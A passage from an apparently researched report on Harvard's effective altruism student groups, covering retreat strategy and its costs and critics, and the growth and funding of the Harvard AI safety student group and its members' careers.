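The office had not opened by March 2023. Levin told Scott and Wall-Feng that CEA had signed the lease and begun preparing the space when Open Philanthropy put the grant under review, and that CEA was now trying to sublet it. In April, according to Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation USA* (2023), Open Philanthropy recommended a second grant of $7,644,020 for a Harvard Square office. Open Philanthropy (2023) explained that the recipient was the same organization under a new name. It is unclear whether the second grant added to the first or replaced it.

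### Levin's case for retreats

In April 2022 Levin argued that retreats should be a top priority for university groups, perhaps the top one. People he met at EA conferences kept telling him that they had more or less agreed with EA for some time without changing their plans, until they went on a retreat and realized that they ought to change their lives.

Like the organizer at Tufts, he thought the classroom feel of intro fellowships kept students from acting on the ideas. He also thought that ambitious students choose careers largely based on how they see themselves. He had seen himself as a "public policy generalist", and found it hard to ask what would do the most good until it felt safe to let go of that identity. A weekend retreat gave people long conversations, time to reflect and new friends who had already made such a change. He believed it could do in a day or two what might otherwise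 take months or years, and Scott and Wall-Feng quoted him as saying it could speed up the process by as much as 100 times.

Levin's evidence was weak for such a big claim, because he heard these stories at EA conferences, where he was unlikely to meet anyone who had been on a retreat and then lost interest. An organizer named Michael replied that retreats had given him many contacts but had not made him much more ambitious or productive, and asked whether a few walks around campus would bring most of the same benefit for less work. Levin thought not, because a walk does not put people in a "self-contained social world" for two days.

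Most of his design rules were meant to support that social world. Fewer than half of the people on a retreat should be newcomers. Guests should stay at least one night and preferably two, early in the semester or over a long weekend, when they have little work. The schedule should leave plenty of time for one-on-one conversations, and the venue should have one obvious gathering room. He suggested inviting about one EA professional for every ten guests and choosing somewhere with a view of the horizon. He also warned organizers against running sessions and logistics at the same time, because errands such as collecting lunch would take them away from workshops.

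One rule, as Scott and Wall-Feng quoted it, called for a "structured vulnerable/emotional thing". Levin later changed this to a "structured, social reflection activity". He acknowledged from the start that most of the thinking on a retreat was social and emotional, but denied that this was manipulation, saying the aim was to help people act on values they already held.

### Two weekends, or one

Levin described a retreat held that spring by "HEA", which could mean his own university-wide group or both Harvard groups together. Fifty people registered and about 32 came. He estimated that it took only ten to twelve hours to organize, because the retreat center provided meals and the organizers already had workshops prepared. A policy retreat he had run in Washington took around 35 hours to organize.

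| | Program |
| --- | --- |
| Friday evening | Arrivals and board games |
| Saturday morning | Opening session, hikes and free time |
| Saturday afternoon | Three sessions, each with a choice between one-on-one walks and workshops on subjects such as forecasting and AI policy |
| Saturday evening | Hamming circles, hot tub and fire pit |
| Sunday | Walks, career reflection and closing session |

In a Hamming circle, three to five people spend 20 minutes on a problem that one of them has, then move on to the next person. A circle of five takes an hour and 40 minutes. The problem might be how to raise money for a startup, or whether one can personally do anything about existential risk. Scott and Wall-Feng also found an example in which someone has to speak at his father's funeral and has nothing kind to say. An evening of this could make strangers feel close.

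Scott and Wall-Feng reported on a 2022 weekend at Essex Woods, a venue an hour north of campus that charged about $5,000 a night. Part of an Open Philanthropy grant paid for Arete fellows and the university-wide group to go. Like the retreat Levin described, the weekend included workshops, games, a hot tub and Hamming circles. It may well have been the same retreat, but Levin did not name his venue, and Scott and Wall-Feng did not give the weekend's dates.

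The organizers knew the expense might bother people, and their feedback form asked how uncomfortable the spending had made attendees feel, but the answers are not public. Mysoré, an Arete fellow, questioned what EA spent on space, food and socials: "At a certain point you have to ask yourself: What is effective about that?"

Levin compared the spending to what companies pay to recruit staff. He said some problems are short of people much more than money, and that AI safety is an extreme case. He guessed that several people had joined EA because of a retreat, and said this was "absolutely something that we would have paid this money for". Similarly, Shuman thought $1,000 would be well spent if it led five promising people to do AI safety research instead of other AI research.

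Levin guessed that perhaps 5–10% of attendees might have a major shift in priorities, such as going from a mild interest in EA's approach to climate policy to alarm about existential risk. Of 32 people, that would be two or three. Rent for two nights at Essex Woods would be about $10,000, or roughly $3,300 to $5,000 for each person whose priorities changed.

This calculation doesn't measure cost-effectiveness, partly because it leaves out travel and the organizers' time. Levin said he had little confidence in the percentage, and the attendance and rent figures may come from different weekends. Some of the changes would fade, and some would have happened anyway. If only one in four changes lasted and depended on the retreat, the rent for each person who changed in that way would rise to between $13,000 and $20,000.

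That would still be far below CEA's figure of $8 million per career. Even if that figure were a hundred times too high, a career would be worth $80,000, at least four times the rent per person. So the rent matters much less than whether the people who changed their plans had good reasons.

### The objections, and Levin's change of mind

Three months after getting involved in EA, the former Columbia president flew to San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat for longtermist organizers. Almost everyone he spoke to there told him that AI safety was the most important problem. He told himself not to change his views too much after any one conversation, but he went home a longtermist who prioritized AI safety. Several months later, after reading some criticisms of EA, he decided that he had been "duped".

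He argued that a retreat weakens people's usual defenses against bad arguments. Newcomers in an unfamiliar place do not want to contradict their hosts. The schedule leaves them no time to look up counterarguments, so they have to trust the confident people around them, and by the time they get home the ideas already seem likely. Being asked to choose the world's most important problem makes this worse, because students can easily adopt the group's answer and believe they worked it out themselves.

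His evidence was also personal, and he admitted that he knew other universities only through their organizers. He suspected that he was exaggerating how much organizers influence people, since those who get deeply involved often held similar views beforehand. The retreat he later ran for students from Columbia, Cornell, NYU and Penn convinced none of them to take EA seriously, which suggests that retreats are less persuasive than either he or Levin expected. Still, his account of the San Francisco retreat describes a real weakness in Levin's plan. A majority of committed members, a remote location and little time alone would help people act on a bad argument as much as on a good one.

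A commenter who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, saw a possible way around this. The Center's workshops were also deliberately intense, but the staff taught ways of thinking and, in the commenter's experience, never pushed a conclusion about AI. Harvard's spring retreat also taught ways of thinking, with workshops on forecasting and on changing one's mind, but AI policy was the only cause with its own workshop, and the organizers offered it twice.

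The objection applies to recruitment more generally. In December 2021 Jurkovic posted a sample conversation for bringing up EA "organically". In it, another student asks the organizer what he wants to study, and he replies that he is trying to find out what would let him do the most good. If the student stays enthusiastic, the organizer suggests an intro fellowship. This is fairly harmless, but it selects for enthusiasm. In an early 2023 talk, an organizer with almost seven years' experience of EA student groups warned that overeager recruiters drive away skeptics and end up with members who agree too easily. The recruiters may never find out that they are doing this, because the skeptics just stop coming. By October 2024 CEA thought its groups were "pretty far from that world".

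Levin withdrew his argument in August 2023. He now thought student groups should mainly help people learn a lot and become excellent at useful things, in places where they could work and talk together. He changed his mind partly because of the success of HAIST, Harvard's AI safety group. He also saw some merit in the Columbia criticism, and said retreats were more costly than he had realized. He now preferred the word "workshop" to "retreat", and wanted each event to have a definite purpose and audience. His example was a meeting in Washington where people new to AI policy could get to know others already working there.

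He still thought groups should consider holding retreats if they had the capacity and a specific need, and he did not say that retreats fail to change people's priorities. National funders also saw value in retreats, and when Open Philanthropy ended undergraduate stipends the following year, Rose named them among the expenses still worth paying for.

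## How did members move from these programs into AI safety?

The Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) grew out of a semester of campus outreach, during which organizers gave students copies of *The Precipice*, ran reading groups and held weekly dinners about existential risk. In the spring of 2022, undergraduates Xander Davies and Fiona Pollack founded HAIST for students who might work on AI safety. The organizers emailed everyone they knew to be interested and followed up individually, and nearly everyone joined. Three months later the group had at least 15 active members, almost all of them seriously considering careers in the field. HAIST's success helped change Levin's mind about retreats.

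HAIST's organizers credited the earlier outreach with much of this success, because it had given them people to invite. They also said the group would not have existed without Pollack, Levin and Jurkovic, who all organized for Harvard's EA groups at some point. It is less clear whether HCEA itself ran the outreach, since a separate Harvard-MIT Project on Existential Risk was also active by that September.

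Davies described a different route for himself, telling The Harvard Crimson that he decided to start HAIST after he began doing machine-learning research and confronted arguments that increasingly powerful AI "might pose serious risks to humanity." This explains why he wanted a group and is compatible with the other account, which covers where he found its members. He also said he was trying to create the community he wished he'd had when he first got interested, which suggests that Harvard's EA groups had not given him one.

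HAIST did not call itself an EA organization, but it shared many members with HCEA. In September 2022, Harvard EA held an open house with HAIST and the existential risk project. The evening began with a short introduction to effective altruism, and students could then ask about all the groups' programs.

Some money for EA organizing also went to AI safety. In February 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $75,000 for Pollack to organize the EA community at Harvard. She later told Scott and Wall-Feng that she no longer organized for the EA group, and that she had spent about $14,000 of the grant, nearly a fifth, on HAIST with Open Philanthropy's approval. Of that, $7,200 went to software such as Airtable and Squarespace, and most of the rest paid for lodging at a workshop in Arlington, Virginia, with MIT's AI safety group.

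### A technical pitch

HAIST's organizers wanted students to see AI safety as one of the most interesting problems, as well as one of the most important. They thought this would attract people with no particular interest in EA, so they kept general discussion of existential risk to a minimum and filled the meetings with research. Members met on Mondays from 5:30 to 7:30, ate dinner, read papers in silence and then discussed them. One topic was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Students did not need to know much beforehand, but the organizers expected them to be considering a career in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

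HCEA may have borrowed this format from HAIST when it dropped Arete's homework, although CEA's syllabus is another possible source.

That fall HAIST expanded quickly alongside a sister group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). The organizers advertised on the course sites and Slack channels of advanced math and computer science classes, and asked well-connected members to message their friends. Across both groups, over 230 people applied to the introductory fellowship and about 130 enrolled in 13 reading groups, according to the organizers' *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*.

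The organizers adapted a curriculum by Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI. If the groups that met early in the week got little out of an article, the organizers tried to replace it before the later groups met. They also held discussion leaders to a higher standard than Arete did. All but one of the leaders had done research on their group's topic, and most were PhD students.

By the end of November, only about 60 of the 130 fellows were still attending. This 46% rate was less than half of Arete's completion rate in 2018–19. The organizers said attrition was much worse at MIT, where the program started later and had no office, but didn't give separate figures. They also thought they had taken too long to reach the technical material. Many fellows named interpretability as their favorite subject, but it came in weeks seven and eight, after many others had left.

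Only the fellows who stayed could compare the later weeks with the earlier ones, which weakens this evidence. Those who left might have wanted something else. The groups also ran two fellowships on AI governance, where 14 of 15 participants stayed. That is a small sample, and the participants may have been unusually committed, but the contrast makes it hard to credit technical content alone with keeping students interested.

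The program also took a lot of work. More than a dozen organizers across the two groups each put in over ten hours a week, or at least 120 hours in total. A research program for 20 students started only in late October, and most of them did little research that term. One organizer said he had told students that some of the projects probably wouldn't help with alignment but would teach them research skills, which was a more modest aim than the Impact Research Initiative's.

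### Weekends with researchers

HAIST and MAIA held two retreats that semester, organized by Levin and Kuhan Jeyapragasan. A total of 85 people attended, including guests from OpenAI, Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The organizers called the retreats "unusually impactful" because several participants at each said they had become significantly more likely to pursue careers in alignment or a related field. The organizers did not say how many, and the 85 included people who already had such careers, so the result can't be checked against Levin's earlier guess about how many people a retreat changes.

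Levin, posting as tlevin, wrote that after a retreat called Icecone he had gone from "probably will work in biosecurity" to probably working in AI policy or building the EA movement. This is better evidence than most because he named both his old and new plans, but it is one person's recollection.

Levin published some survey results from Harvard EA's spring 2022 retreat, including answers to the question about spending. The wording matches the form that Scott and Wall-Feng described from Essex Woods, so this was very probably the same retreat. Eighteen people rated their discomfort with the spending from 1 to 10, and the mean was 3.1. One person answered 9 but also said the retreat had made them much keener to be part of EA, and Levin agreed that they had quite possibly misread the scale. He also acknowledged that people who accept a free weekend away are not a fair sample of those who might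 object to the cost.

### Was HCEA "only focused on longtermism and AI"?

When Zazie Huml joined HCEA, they found "no major initiative" in global health or international development, and only a couple of people involved with animal rights. Huml recalled that the group "was only focused on longtermism and AI." Huml's first reaction, as they told Scott and Wall-Feng, was that this was not their community.

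Jurkovic, the president, said the group tried "not to present unfairly biased opinions towards any particular world problem" and gave students the tools to examine the facts themselves. He guessed that more people in HCEA were working on AI than on other problems, but said students could pursue other causes through groups such as Harvard College Animal Advocates.

Jurkovic and Huml could both be right, because Jurkovic was describing how HCEA presented the causes and Huml what members worked on. The Arete syllabus did cover several of those causes. But a student who joined because of malaria nets might still have been surprised by how little there was to do about malaria after the fellowship ended.

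Jurkovic took the danger from AI seriously. In July 2022 he wrote on the EA Forum that existential risks were among the most likely causes of death for college-age people. He assumed a 50% chance of superhuman AI by 2045 and at least a 10% chance of dying if it arrived. He put the risk of death from AI in the next few years at around 1 in 6,000, but did not show his calculation. Multiplying his two assumptions gives a 5% chance of death by 2045, or about 1 in 460 each year if the risk were spread evenly, so he presumably expected most of the danger to come later. Someone with this view would have good reason to spend his own time on AI, but could still run a balanced introductory course.

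Huml stayed after someone in the group told them they could get resources for their own projects. They became HCEA's global health lead and one of its four board members, and ran several projects, including a study with the Lead Exposure Elimination Project of where people in lower-income countries are exposed to lead. Huml still did not fully share the group's values, but appreciated its money and access to experts. HCEA was evidently willing to support work outside AI, but a member who had nearly left had to start it.

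### The AI group on its own

Levin co-founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) to support AI safety research and outreach at Harvard, MIT and elsewhere. It was hiring by December 2022. CEA at first received the money for HAIST's office, and CBAI later took over that role. Open Philanthropy remained the main known funder. In the table, the figure for the first office grant comes from Scott and Wall-Feng. The other figures come from Open Philanthropy's grant listings and its separate notice of a later office lease.

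| Grant | Recipient | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $250,000 | CEA | Rent and refurbish HAIST's office for one year |
| $151,678 | CBAI | Lease office space for HAIST |
| $550,000 | CBAI | AI safety education and outreach for Harvard students |
| $387,741 | CBAI | Outreach and education, including the Harvard and MIT groups |
| $1,170,000 | CBAI | Operating costs of the Harvard and MIT groups |

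Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024) dates the largest grant to October 2024 but doesn't give the split between the two groups. By then HAIST had become the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). The group grew from about 35 Harvard and MIT students in March 2023 to about 60 members a year later, and has since reported about 95 across the College and several graduate schools.

Members still sometimes appealed to duty. In Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024), Gabriel Wu, then AISST's director, recalled telling another member, Naomi Bashkansky, that he would probably go into academia. She replied that he was one of the few people with the power to make a difference, and that it was his duty to do so even if academia was more comfortable. Wu went on to plan a career in AI safety. HAIST's technical pitch may have helped students get interested, but a friend's moral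 argument seems to have influenced Wu's choice of career.

AISST was not yet an officially recognized student organization at the time, and Wu complained that no Harvard class addressed AI safety the way its members thought of it. In the spring of 2025, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies technology and society, ran a speaker series with the group (Berkman Klein Center, *BKC x AISST Event Series*, 2025). That fall, Harvard offered a computer science course on AI safety, and students had to complete a homework assignment to apply for a seat (*AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, 2025).

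By 2026 AISST's main programs were two eight-week fellowships, one technical and one on policy. *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* reports that the technical program gets more than 100 applicants each semester, accepts about half, and asks for some familiarity with machine learning. *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* reports similar numbers for the policy program, which doesn't require experience in AI or policy. Each fellowship draws roughly three times as many applications as the average EA group in CEA's pilot did in 2024. AISST generally expects students to complete one of its own fellowships before applying for membership, so they no longer need to go through HCEA first.

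In the fall of 2026, MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* still advertised joint weekend retreats with AISST every semester. CAIAC, another student AI safety group, attended one in April 2025 at Essex Woods, with speakers from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, an organization that tests what advanced AI systems can do. For students who wanted to go further, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) offered full-time training. Its *Apply Now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety* invited up to 15 people to a paid ten-week program in early 2026, and its *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)* offered nine weeks with a $10,000 stipend.

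AISST also publicized its members' research. AISST (2024) counted over 24 papers and policy works since that June, but some were by postdocs and PhD students who were already established researchers. Three were papers on medical scans by the same postdoc. The count is therefore a poor measure of what the club taught its members, although undergraduates led some of the work. Carson Ezell, for example, was a first author of a paper arguing that outside auditors need to see more of an AI system than its inputs and outputs.

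### Three careers

Stephen Casper, who wrote the Arete materials, is now an assistant professor at Harvard Kennedy School. He previously completed a PhD at MIT and a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Stephen Casper*. The Harvard Crimson's *Stephen M. Casper* (2020) confirms his role at HCEA and says he had been writing deep-learning papers for a few years. His interest in the technology therefore developed alongside his EA organizing, and it is hard to say whether one led to the other.

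Jurkovic followed a more direct path. After leading HCEA, he became AISST's deputy director and interned at METR in the summer of 2024. According to METR's *Nikola Jurkovic*, he now works there on evaluations, threat modeling and AI forecasting. But he had already discovered EA before college, in the comments under a YouTube video about veganism.

Levin's own biography lists the university-wide EA group, CBAI and HAIST, followed by a job helping Open Philanthropy direct its AI governance funding. He is the clearest case of someone whose plans changed along the way, but he was not an HCEA officer in this period. He said the change came after a retreat, but he did not name its organizers.

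Even a much longer list could not show what these people would have done without the programs. It would lack a comparison group, as Arete's retention figures do, and would leave out everyone who took the same courses and chose other work. Some of the people listed might have found AI safety another way, as Davies did through his research, and this has probably become easier over time. In Wu and Jurkovic's survey of 326 Harvard undergraduates, 40% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

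The soup-kitchen argument also applies to jobs, because METR would presumably have hired someone else if it had not hired Jurkovic. HAIST's organizers recognized that the club could do more harm than good, since a student who learned about AI through it might later help build a dangerous system.
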